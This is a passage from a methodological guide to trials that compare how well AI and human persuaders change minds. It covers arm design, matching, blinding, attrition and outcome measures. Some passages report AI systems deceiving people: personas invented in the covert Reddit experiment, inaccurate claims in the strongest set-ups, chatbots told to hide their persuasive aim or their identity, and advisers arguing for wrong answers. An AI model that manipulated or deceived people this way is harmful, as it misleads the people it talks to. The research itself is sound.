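Supervised fine-tuning did better in a smaller experiment, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers trained a small Llama model in three stages and kept a copy after each. The first stage used conspiracy texts, the second used persuasive arguments, and the third used pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, from which the model learned to favour the stronger (*preference optimisation*). They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts by one of the three copies, texts by GPT-4, or neutral texts. Participants read one text on each of ten issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico, and rated their agreement before and after.

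The results come from people's own ratings. A model, DeepSeek-V3, classified sample texts as coherent or gibberish, but only to help choose the training settings.

Training on persuasive arguments raised the average change from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.076 (interval roughly 0.02 to 0.13) and a standardised effect of 0.30. Preference optimisation added another 0.007 (interval roughly −0.05 to 0.06). The best guess is that it did almost nothing, but the trial can't rule out a gain nearly as large as the one estimated for training on persuasive arguments.

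The 0.30 is an improvement over a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites. No arm used the starting model, which still refused some requests to be persuasive, so these figures don't show what training would add to an ordinary model. The weakness of the comparison model may explain why imitation helped here and not in the *Science* experiments, though those also used conversation instead of short texts.

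GPT-4's average was 0.055, practically the same as the neutral text's 0.056. The small model trained to persuade did better than GPT-4, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of persuasion training because the two models also differ in developer, size and training history. The GPT-4 result is also odd, since the same model persuaded people in several other trials. A supplementary analysis even puts GPT-4 ahead of the neutral text at low, middling and high starting attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with the equal averages. The study was not preregistered, and its GPT-4 figure deserves little weight.

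### Scaffolding on a small budget

A team that cannot train a model can still build something more elaborate than a single prompt. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap commercial model, in four kinds of written debate. One used a plain prompt, one gave the model the participant's personal details, and one encouraged it to use statistics, which it could invent. In the fourth, "mixed" version, three copies of the model discussed tactics in private before one replied, using both the personal details and the statistics. The mixed version cost less than half a cent per debate.

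Only 33 people took part. Each had all four debates and read two prepared arguments, one written by a person and one by the model. The mixed version moved people towards its side 51% of the time (95% CI 34 to 68), compared with 32% (16 to 48) for the human-written text. (This 51% is a share of conversations and is unrelated to the 51% in the *Science* paper.) If the two figures are treated as independent, the interval for their 19 pp difference is about −5 to 43, so the advantage could easily be chance.

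Even a precise result would have been hard to interpret, because the model could answer objections while the human baseline was a fixed text. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that debates between humans would have been a better baseline. The mixed version also combined three changes, so nobody can tell whether the private discussion helped. Adding only the personal details made the model, if anything, less persuasive than the plain prompt did. The trial is more useful for showing that such scaffolds are cheap, and that a well-funded team therefore has little excuse for testing only one prompt.

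### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich compared generic and fine-tuned arms in real arguments on r/ChangeMyView, without informing the people they were trying to persuade. r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta" (unrelated to the persuasion delta).

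According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, their accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. Software randomly assigned each post to one of three arms. In the generic arm, the models were given only the post. In the personalised arm, they were also given the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's history. The fine-tuned arm used a version of GPT-4o trained on old comments that had earned deltas. In all three arms, the system wrote 16 drafts, a model picked the best, and a researcher checked it before it was posted, so even the generic arm used a fairly elaborate scaffold.

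| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised arm | 18.0% | 13 to 25 |
| Generic arm | 16.8% | 12 to 23 |
| Fine-tuned arm | 9.0% | 5 to 14 |
| Other forum members | 2.7% | 2 to 3 |

The fine-tuned arm did about half as well as the generic one. If the 478 posts in the analysis were split evenly across the arms, the gap of 7.8 percentage points has an interval of roughly 0.5 to 15 points. The fine-tuned arm was therefore probably worse, but perhaps only slightly.

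The generic and personalised arms drew on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, while the fine-tuned arm used only GPT-4o. The difference in results may therefore come from the other two models, or from the greater variety of drafts to choose from, so it doesn't show that the training did harm. Still, the result fits the finding in the *Science* experiments that imitating successful conversations adds little. Training a model to write like successful human commenters may also remove some of the features of its writing that made it more persuasive than they were.

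The human figure has a different weakness, because the researchers randomly assigned posts among the AI arms but not between humans and AI. Forum members chose where to comment and how much effort to put in, and many of their comments may have been quick remarks. The researchers also skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, and dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts that were later deleted. The AI usually replied within minutes, but the result held after adjustment for timing.

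The claim that AI did three to six times better than humans therefore rests on comparing a carefully prepared system with whatever replies forum members happened to post. Experienced members are a more demanding comparison, and the personalised arm's success rate was higher than that of 98% of the members who had already earned at least 30 deltas. But those members also chose which posts to answer, which could have raised their success rates if they chose easy ones. A paired baseline would have required recruiting people to answer a random share of the same posts.

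Some of the AI's success may also have come from lying about who it was. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes comments in which the AI posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Inventing a personal history might well persuade people, but it's a different capability from arguing well.

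None of the forum's members had consented to take part, and its moderators didn't know about the study. The university's ethics committee had approved it, but 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee had also called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes that it had no legal power to enforce. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval, but the principal investigator received a warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish.

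The figures therefore come from a short summary written while the experiment was still running. Secrecy avoids one problem of ordinary trials, where people may behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. But researchers can also compare fine-tuned and generic arms with participants' consent. The UK participants in the *Science* experiments knew beforehand that they might talk to an AI, and learned afterwards that it was meant to persuade them.

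### What to record about each arm

Readers can't judge a model arm from the model's name. The table lists what they need to know, with a reason for each item.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model version, and the starting model for any trained arm | Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 pp |
| Dates and settings | When the conversations took place, how the team accessed the model, and the value of every setting | Developers change models and default settings |
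| Instructions | The full prompt, including the goal, the strategy and any limits on lying | Strategies differed by up to 3.8 pp |
| Tools and extra steps | Web search, personal details, number of drafts, and how the system chose between them | Choosing among drafts with a reward model added 2.32 pp to the Llama models |
| Refusals | How often the model declined to argue or argued the wrong side, and what happened to those conversations | A refusal lowers the arm's average |
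| Development | How many prompts and versions the team tried, on whom, and why it stopped | An arm can be weak for lack of effort |

Default settings are easy to overlook. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a trial about signing petitions, reports using OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, with every setting left at the provider's default. That is clear, but a reader would have to find out what the defaults were at the time. Copying the values into the record takes a minute and saves readers that search.

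Refusals should stay in the analysis, for the same reason that persuaders who ignore their AI assistant should. If a model moves people by 10 pp when it complies, but refuses in one conversation in ten and has no effect there, the arm's average is 9 pp. That is the right figure for someone who has to use the model as it is. Someone who could get around the refusals would get an effect closer to 10 pp, so the refusal rate is worth reporting separately. Some refusals are hard to spot, as when a model presents both sides. A simple way to catch these is to ask participants which side the messages argued for, as the team did in two of the *Science* experiments.

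The amount of development is the item that teams seem most likely to leave out, and it can change the conclusion. Hackenburg and Tappin's team estimated what would happen if someone combined the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. The effect was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average set-up. The gap of 6.5 pp is larger than the AI's lead over any group of human experts in the 2026 trial. (The price was accuracy: 30% of the claims in the strongest set-up were inaccurate, against 16% on average.)

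If a team tries 20 prompts and reports the best one's score, that score is partly luck, as with the "best of three" propaganda articles. For this estimate, Hackenburg and Tappin's team avoided the problem by using one part of the data to predict which combinations would do best and another part to measure their effect. In a smaller trial, the simplest equivalent is to choose the prompt in a pilot and then run the main trial on new people.

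A model arm has no natural finishing point, but a log of the pilot results helps readers judge how much room for improvement was left. If the last few rounds of changes made no difference, the arm is probably near the limit of what those methods can do. If each round was still adding a point when the money ran out, the measured delta between the model and human arms is better read as a minimum for what a determined actor could achieve.

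## Running live conversations: matching, blinding, message length and dropout

Unlike a test of prewritten messages, a live trial needs the persuader and persuadee online at the same time, which is easy to arrange with a model but hard with a person. If people in the human arm give up while waiting for a partner, or can easily tell whether that partner is a person or a model, the persuasion delta will partly reflect how the team ran its sessions.

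### A session from start to finish

In the invented road-pricing trial, a persuadee opens the study on a recruitment website, reads a consent form and agrees to take part. They rate the statement from 0 to 100 and answer questions about themselves. Software then randomly assigns them to an arm, finds a free persuader and opens the chat. Afterwards they rate the statement again, rate their partner, and read a debriefing that explains the purpose of the trial.

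Participants have to give their first rating before assignment, because knowing something about their arm may change their answers. It also helps to assign them as late as possible, because anyone who drops out before assignment makes the sample smaller but can't make the arms differ.

The rules of the conversation can favour one kind of persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues limited conversations to 10 turns and required the two sides to alternate strictly. The persuadee could leave after the second turn, and the chat closed if either side was silent for four minutes. A turn limit gives a slow typist as many messages as a fast one, whereas a time limit tends to favour the model because it writes faster.

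Jones, Wong and colleagues set a five-minute time limit in their November 2026 study of trust in AI advisers, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The advisers sometimes argued for wrong answers, so the consent form warned participants that the study involved some deception. The debriefing told them that the adviser had been instructed to argue for particular answers, and gave the correct answer to every question they had seen. A trial about road pricing has no correct answers to list, but the team can still tell participants who their partner was and that some of the partner's factual claims may have been wrong.

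Many trials save money by giving each persuadee several conversations, but people may learn about their partner along the way. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each further question, which would leave roughly 4 points by the tenth. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. The overall lead of 7.6 points averages over all ten questions, so a trial with one question might have reported a much larger lead. The attitude experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues also let people return for conversations on other issues, but the AI's lead remained when only persuadees' first sessions were analysed.

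### What persuadees know about their partner

In a *blinded* trial, persuadees don't know which arm they are in. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell them whether their partner was human or AI. Jones and colleagues called both kinds of partner "an advisor" and warned that the advisor might not always be correct. Liu and colleagues told people that their partner could be either a person or an AI. This last approach seems the best default, since it is honest about both possibilities without revealing which arm a person is in.

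Blinding matters because participants' beliefs about their partner may affect persuasion. Stanford University (2025) describes two experiments in which people were more receptive to counterarguments they believed came from AI. In two others, they were more willing to share such arguments and felt less hostile to the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their effect. These findings give little support to the idea that people discount messages from AI, and believing a message came from AI could well make people more receptive to it.

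Withholding the partner's identity doesn't stop people from guessing it. In the adviser study, 94% of those who had talked to the model correctly judged it to be an AI, but 53% of those who had talked to a person also thought they had talked to an AI. The team had delayed the model's messages by a tenth of a second per character, so the typical gap between messages was almost the same in both arms (30 seconds for the model and 32 for humans). But the model's messages were about four times as long (237 characters against 56), and few people can type 237 characters in 30 seconds.

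Unequal guessing like this can bias the delta. Suppose that believing one's partner is an AI moves people an extra 2 pp. With the guesses above, the belief adds 0.94 × 2 = 1.9 pp to the model arm and 0.53 × 2 = 1.1 pp to the human arm, so it accounts for 0.8 pp of the delta. In the adviser study's human arm, persuasion was about the same whether people thought their partner was an AI (51%) or a person (47%), but with only 123 people, that comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

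It's worth asking persuadees what they thought their partner was. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask directly, because most people took part several times and the question could have affected their later conversations. A team can avoid this problem by asking only after each person's last conversation.

The team also needs a rule for how to reply when persuadees ask whether they are talking to a bot. In the small study described by UBC, the model was told not to reveal that it was a computer. If the model refuses to answer while human persuaders say they are human, the difference would unblind the trial. The model and the human persuaders could both reply that the study's rules don't allow them to say, which also avoids making the model lie.

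Hiding the partner's identity suits a trial that compares how well AI and human arguments persuade. A charity whose chatbot will introduce itself as an AI would learn more from telling participants in both arms whether their partner is an AI or a human. To separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of knowing who made them, a team could randomly choose which participants to tell within each arm. Walter could not make this choice in his immigration experiment, because the recruitment platform required him to disclose the human partners.

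*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting who was blinded among participants, administrators, outcome assessors and analysts. In most persuasion trials, the persuadees give the final rating, so blinding them blinds both the participants and the outcome assessors. Human persuaders can't be blinded to their arm because they know they are human. Analysts can work with arms labelled A and B until they have settled every choice in the analysis, which is easy to arrange.

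### When no human is free

A model can talk to a hundred participants at once, while a human persuader can usually manage only one. Software may therefore assign a participant to the human arm when no persuader is free, and some obvious ways of handling this break the random assignment.

In the adviser study's fourth experiment, American participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and some then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and had to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was correct. Participants saw the right answer after each conversation.

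Software initially assigned people to the human condition with a probability of 70%. Anyone who found no partner within three minutes moved to the model condition. These people made up 66 of the 141 persuadees in the model condition (47%), and they were there because of when they arrived and who else was online.

People ended up with the answer their adviser argued for 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a human. The odds of this outcome were about 3.2 times as high with GPT-5 (95% interval roughly 2.4 to 4.2). Both percentages overstate how often advisers changed people's minds, because in two of the first four conversations the adviser argued for the answer the person had already given. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed with the person, the success rate was about 71% for GPT-5 and 48% for humans.

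Jones and colleagues reran the analysis without the reassigned people to check whether they explained the result, and the model's lead remained clearly significant. This is reassuring, but it corrects only the model arm, which then contains people who arrived at all sorts of times. The human arm still contains only those who found a partner.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the type of persuader makes no difference. Of 1,000 persuadees, 800 arrive at busy times and move by 6 pp. The other 200 arrive when no human is free and would move by 10 pp, perhaps because people who do surveys late at night have weaker opinions on road pricing. Software assigns 70% of each group to the human arm.

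| Procedure | Human arm (pp) | Model arm (pp) | False lead for the model (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move unmatched people to the model arm | 6.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Move them, then leave them out of the analysis | 6.0 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Randomise only people for whom a human is free | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

Excluding the reassigned people removes slightly more than half of the spurious lead. In the adviser study, the people who failed to find a partner would have had to be extraordinarily persuadable to produce an 18-point gap, so the model's advantage is probably real. This bias couldn't be dismissed as easily in a trial looking for a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points.

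In that study, the model's lead over humans also depended heavily on how often advisers had been right earlier in the session. When they had been right in all four previous conversations, the model succeeded on the last question 90% of the time and humans 51%, a gap of 39 points. When they had been right only half the time, the figures were 55% and 45%, a gap of 10 points. Most persuasion trials give no feedback on whether advisers were right, so the size of the lead doesn't transfer to them.

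#### Safer ways to match people

The best remedy is for the software to check that a human persuader is free before it randomly assigns the persuadee. If the persuadee is assigned to the model, the human persuader stays free for the next arrival. Any wait for a human persuader happens before assignment and affects both arms equally. People who arrive when none is free can come back later, or join a separate comparison between the model and the control.

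A less satisfactory option is to keep unmatched people in the human arm and record their final rating anyway, although this resembles the analysis by assignment that suits persuaders who ignore their AI assistant. If a fifth of the human arm never had a conversation, a true human effect of 7 pp would shrink to 5.6 pp, and a model's lead of 5 pp would grow to 6.4 pp. These estimates would be right for a charity that expects to be just as short of staff. Usually, though, the shortage is specific to the trial, and the team wants to know the effect when the two people do talk.

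Hackenburg and colleagues assigned participants to a human or an AI as they arrived, and those assigned to a human were less likely to get a partner. They reduced this imbalance by opening the study only in set four-hour windows, when both human persuaders and models were available. They report that the unequal matching didn't change who ended up in the analysis, and that neither the unequal matching nor the longer wait for a human changed the AI's lead.

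Calculating the admission rate beforehand helps to prevent shortages of canvassers. If ten canvassers are online and a conversation takes 14 minutes, one of them becomes free every 84 seconds on average. If half of all persuadees go to the human arm, the team can admit about one person every 42 seconds. In practice the rate should be somewhat slower, because people arrive in bunches and canvassers need breaks.

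The team should also record how the assignment worked. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the software, the random seed, the timing and the ratio between arms, and including a diagram of how many people reached each stage. The diagram can reveal problems that percentages alone would not show. In the adviser study, for example, only 75 of the 386 people in the final sample (19%) had gone straight to the model, although the stated probability was 30%. A gap that large would be unusual by chance, though it may have an innocent explanation, such as a change of ratio partway through.

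### Should the model write as slowly as a person?

The AI in the Hackenburg trial sent 294 words in under a second, while the elite debaters sent 54 words in 95 seconds. A sceptic might say that the trial therefore compared typing speeds rather than persuasiveness, and that a fair trial would limit the AI to a human pace.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by adding an arm with a constrained AI. It used the same kind of models, but software delayed each reply and the prompt asked for messages about as long as those debaters had written. The delays varied randomly around a target of 92 seconds, as a person's would.

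| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Effect relative to the unconstrained AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters was 4.1 pp without the constraint and 0.0 pp with it (95% CI −1.7 to 1.6). The constraint thus removed the whole of the estimated lead, though either side could still be ahead by a point or so. (Calling this a tie would strictly require an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference lies within a margin set in advance.)

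This is strong evidence that the AI's speed and message length matter, because the team assigned people to the two versions at random. It doesn't show which matters more, since both changed together. Length seems more likely, because conversations had a turn limit but no time limit, so a slow AI could still send as many messages as a fast one unless people got bored and left. Two more arms, one with long, slow messages and one with short, fast ones, would show which matters more.

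#### Keeping the average length on target

Getting a model to write messages of a given length is harder than it sounds. Some of the models consistently overshot the requested length and others undershot it. The team therefore gave up on controlling each message and adjusted the request every day, separately for each model, so that the average would come out right by the end:

next target = (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p)

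Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. The formula follows from requiring the model's past and future messages together to average E, so pM + (1 − p) × next target = E.

Suppose the target average message length is 51 words, and halfway through the trial the model has averaged 61. The target for the second half is then (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words, which would bring the overall average to 51. If the model exceeds that target and averages 45 words over the next quarter of the sample, its running average is 55.7 and the target for the last quarter falls to 37.

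The corrections get larger as the trial goes on. With 90% of the sample collected at an average of 55 words, the formula sets a target of 15 words per message for the final tenth, which is barely enough for one argument. The method also matches only the average length, so people who take part early may get much longer messages than those who take part late. A team should therefore check that the human and model arms run on the same days throughout. Measuring each model's typical message length in a pilot would reduce the corrections needed.

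#### Two comparisons for two purposes

The unconstrained comparison shows what happens if an organisation replaces human persuaders with an AI in a text chat. Speed is one of the AI's real advantages in that setting, and slowing the model down would hide it. The constrained comparison shows whether the AI chooses its words better than an expert under the same limits. On this evidence, it is at most slightly better.

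If a trial can include only one model arm, the unconstrained version is usually the better choice, because someone trying to persuade people would have no reason to make their chatbot wait 92 seconds. The exception is a channel with its own limits, such as short text messages. A campaign can't send 294 words that way whoever writes them, so the constrained comparison is closer to its situation.

The constraint also helps with blinding. People rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like on a scale of 0 to 100. Matching the gaps between messages but not their length helps less, as the adviser study found.

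### Does the number of facts explain the lead?

Longer messages leave more room for facts, and the 2025 experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues linked persuasion to how quickly a model supplies information. The 2026 trial counted each persuader's *fact-checkable claims* (statements that someone could look up). One automated step extracted the claims from the messages and another checked them by searching the web.

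The unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, covering different classes of human and versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone. After adjustment for the number of claims, the difference between humans and the AI was small and could have been zero (−0.9 pp, 95% CI −3.0 to 1.1).

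The persuadees' ratings fit this account. The constraint lowered their ratings by about 11.8 points each for the strength of the partner's arguments and how much they had learned, but by only 6 to 7 points for feeling understood and enjoyment. Claims also predicted persuasion better than words did when the analysis included both.

Nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. The constraint changed it along with length and speed, so the experiment can't show how much of the 4.2 pp loss came from making fewer claims. If all of it did, the fall from 37 claims to 12 would imply a loss of about 2.6 pp for each halving. The 89% also comes from only 13 averages, and the groups behind them differed in many ways besides the number of claims.

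The number of factual claims a persuader makes may partly be a result of persuasion. Someone who finds a conversation interesting asks more questions and stays longer, which draws out more facts, and the same person may have been open to changing their mind from the start. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was associated with success, but advisers might win people over by flattering them or might compliment people who have just agreed. They therefore analysed only advisers' opening messages, taking account of what the other person had first written, and flattery still predicted success. A similar analysis of the claims in each persuader's opening message would be a useful check on the explanation that facts persuade people.

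Models may also persuade better because they sound more certain. In the quiz experiment, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders 14. Liu and colleagues estimated how much of Claude's lead was explained by various features of its writing. Words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for about 1.4 points (95% CI 0.7 to 2.7). The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but too imprecise (−1.4 to 10.9) to show whether length mattered.

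Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same effect and didn't find it. Their AI used fewer of these emphatic words than the humans did, and adjusting for them left its lead intact. Sounding certain therefore can't be the general explanation, although it may have helped Claude on quiz questions, where people were looking for a confident answer.

The facts don't have to be true, either. The number of accurate claims explained less of the variation (75%) than the total number of claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. This is also a correlation, but it is a good reason for a team to fact-check every arm and correct false claims in the debriefing.

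A direct test would randomly assign the number of claims while holding length constant. One version of the model could make three claims per 100 words and another ten, with explanation or anecdote filling the rest. Another test would give human persuaders a sheet of ready-made facts. Until someone runs such trials, the facts explanation is the best supported, but it isn't established.

### People who leave before the final rating

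Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start, but the analysis can use only participants who give a final rating. *Attrition*, the loss of participants between assignment and outcome, is most harmful when it differs by arm. If different kinds of people leave each arm, those who remain are no longer comparable.

Persuadees have more reasons to leave the human arm, where they may have to wait for a partner and then a minute and a half for each reply. If the most impatient persuadees are also the most stubborn, they quit the human arm but stay in the model arm, where they lower the average and make the model look less persuasive than it is. If the impatient persuadees are the most easily persuaded, the bias is reversed. Nobody can observe how those who left would have rated the statement.

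*Lee bounds*, named after the economist David Lee, show how much unequal dropout could bias the result. The method removes people from the arm that kept a larger share of its participants until the shares are equal. It does this twice, first removing the people whose views moved most and then, starting again from the full data, those whose views moved least.

For example, a trial might start with ten people in each arm. All ten finish in the model arm, and their ratings change by 0, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 20 and 30 points, an average of 12. Only eight finish in the human arm, with an average change of 7, so the model appears to lead by 5 points. Two of the ten people in the model arm would presumably have left if they had been paired with a human, but the researchers can't tell which two.

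| People removed from the model arm | Model average | Human average | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.00 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| The two who moved most (20 and 30) | 8.75 | 7.00 | 1.75 |
| The two who moved least (0 and 4) | 14.50 | 7.00 | 7.50 |

The bounds are 1.75 and 7.5 points. The model is still ahead at the lower bound, so attrition alone can't explain its lead in this example. With so few people, chance could still explain it, so a real trial also needs confidence intervals around the bounds.

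The bounds apply only to people who would have finished whichever arm they were assigned to. They also assume that anyone who would finish a conversation with a human would also finish one with the model. This may not hold if waiting in the human arm puts off some people and the model's 294-word messages put off others.

In the Hackenburg trial, dropout after matching was 5.0%, 4.3%, 4.9% and 3.5% in the four experiments. It differed detectably between arms only in the first two, where fewer people were lost from the AI and control arms. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the Lee bounds on the AI's main leads over humans were all above zero, so selective dropout after matching can't account for the result.

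Small differences in attrition can matter when the delta is small. Suppose that 3% of participants leave the model arm and 6% leave the human arm, and that individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. The bounds then lie about 1.4 pp either side of the estimate. Before allowing for chance, the lower bound would be about 3.2 pp for a lead of 4.6 pp, but only 0.6 pp for the hypothetical assisted arm's gain of 2 pp.

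The published rates count only people who had a partner, so they leave out anyone who gave up while waiting for one. If a fifth of the human arm never found a partner and the model arm lost nobody, including those people in the same calculation would give bounds about 7 pp either side of the estimate. That margin is larger than any lead over human experts in the trial's attitude experiments. Later analysis can do little about losses of that size, which is the strongest reason to check that a human partner is available before assigning anyone to an arm.

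Losses after matching are easier to limit. The team can ask everyone for a final rating, including people who left the chat early or whose human partner disappeared, and pay them for giving that rating rather than for finishing the conversation. It can also decide beforehand what gap in attrition between the arms would make it pause, and monitor attrition in each arm during the trial. If the human arm is losing 10% and the model arm 3% on the second day, bringing in more persuaders or admitting persuadees more slowly may still save the comparison.

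## Choosing the outcome and when to measure it

In the road-pricing trial, everyone rates a statement from 0 to 100 at the end. The team could instead ask persuadees how convincing their partner was, invite them to sign a petition, or let them donate part of their payment to a campaign. The same conversations can produce a large delta on one of these outcomes and none on another. The team therefore has to pick its main outcome before it collects any data, and should base the choice on the decision it wants to inform.

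| Outcome | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of how persuasive the partner was | Whether people thought well of the arguments | People can admire an argument and keep their opinion |
| Change in attitude | Whether people report a different opinion | Changing a rating costs nothing, and people near the end of the scale have little room to move |
| Answer to a checkable question | Whether people adopt the persuader's answer, and whether that makes them right or wrong | People may give up a trivia answer more easily than a political view |
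| Choice between options | Whether a persuader can steer a decision | People who barely care which option they get are easy to steer |
| Money given | Whether people will act at some cost to themselves | The cost may be a few pence |

Ratings of the persuader are the easiest outcome to collect and the least useful. In 2018, Daniel O'Keefe pooled 151 pairs of messages that researchers had tested for both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message with the higher rating persuaded more people only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

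Participants' ratings of a persuader can miss its effect on their judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants discussed moral scenarios with two chatbots, one of which had instructions to shift their judgements. They rated the two as equally convincing, but only the chatbot with those instructions changed their judgements. Conversely, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which the style of a fundraising chatbot altered people's trust and empathy without consistently altering their donations. A trial that collects only ratings, like the small UBC comparison of GPT-4 with human persuaders, is therefore weak evidence about whether the AI or the humans change more minds.

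### Attitudes: room to move, and answers that please

Most of these trials measure attitude change, which suits almost any topic and can detect small effects. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three 0-to-100 items for each policy, so that the result didn't depend on one oddly worded item.

However, someone who starts at 95 on a scale that ends at 100 can rise by only 5 points. If the model would otherwise have moved them by 12 points and a human by 7, both will score 5 and the delta will be zero. This *ceiling effect* hides differences between effective persuaders. In the Hackenburg trial, the AI's lead was 8.7 pp for a persuadee a quarter of the way up the range of starting attitudes and 3.7 pp for one three-quarters of the way up. The team thinks the smaller lead may partly reflect a lack of room to move.

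The remedy is to pilot the statements and drop any that most people already support. A team can also admit only people who start below, say, 80, as long as it applies the cut-off before random assignment. The result then applies only to people who aren't yet convinced, who are often the group of interest.

Persuadees may also work out what the researchers hope to find and give answers that fit, which economists call an *experimenter demand effect*. This effect cancels out of the delta if it adds the same amount to every arm, but it may differ between arms. Several 294-word messages in favour of road pricing probably make the study's purpose more obvious than a chat with a canvasser does, but people may feel more obliged to please a partner who seems human.

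Evidence from other kinds of experiment is fairly reassuring about demand effects. *Demand effects in survey experiments* repeated five political science designs with over 12,000 participants and found that telling people the researchers' aim didn't alter the results. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from a review that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects, and that a team that still has doubts can estimate how large the effects could be.

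To get those bounds, a team deliberately creates the pressure. Just before the final rating, it tells a random half of each arm that it expects ratings to rise and the other half that it expects them to fall. The average without this pressure should lie between the two. Suppose ratings in the model arm rise by 13 points with the first hint and 11 with the second, and ratings in the human arm rise by 8 and 7. The delta is then at least 11 − 8 = 3 and at most 13 − 7 = 6. De Quidt (2018) applied this method to 11 classic tasks in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, and the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. For a rating with a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 2.6 points, which is small compared with an AI lead of 8 pp but larger than the 2 pp gain in the invented assisted arm.

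Knowing the purpose can also make people harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,500 UK adults talked to the same chatbot about a policy. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 with a label identifying it as AI. A third group also saw its instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal, and moved by only 6.3 points. If participants had mainly wanted to please the researchers, they would have moved further once they knew the goal. They may have resisted the chatbot, or wanted to show that they had not been fooled.

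That experiment had no human persuader, so nobody knows whether the same disclosure would halve a canvasser's effect. Until someone tests this, it is safest to give persuadees in every arm the same information about their partner's aims.

### A paid quiz with right and wrong answers

The quiz study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured a checkable outcome instead of attitudes, and its design is still one of the best examples of this approach. The team ran the main experiment on 10 February 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is now old, so its lead over humans is mostly of historical interest.

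Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions. Some tested general knowledge, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks, so nobody could look up the answer. The persuader saw the right answer (or, for forecasts, the recent trend) and was told to argue for the right or the wrong one. The pair then chatted for two or three minutes.

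Everyone received £5. The 50 most persuasive humans earned another £10, as did the most accurate quiz takers. Quiz takers who accepted a wrong answer out of politeness reduced their own chance of a bonus, so a wish to please is less likely to explain their answers than it is to explain reported attitudes.

| Outcome | Quiz alone | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude − human (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
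| Followed the persuader, all questions | – | 59.9% | 67.5% | 7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |
| Followed the persuader to the right answer | – | 85.1% | 88.6% | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Followed the persuader to the wrong answer | – | 35.4% | 45.7% | 10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |
| Answered correctly, persuader truthful | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% | 4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |
| Answered correctly, persuader deceptive | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% | −7.3 (−11.7 to −2.9) |

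(The last two intervals are calculated from the published standard deviations. Following a persuader to the "right" answer isn't quite the same as answering correctly, because for forecasts the team counted the recent trend as right, and it held for only 14 of the 18.)

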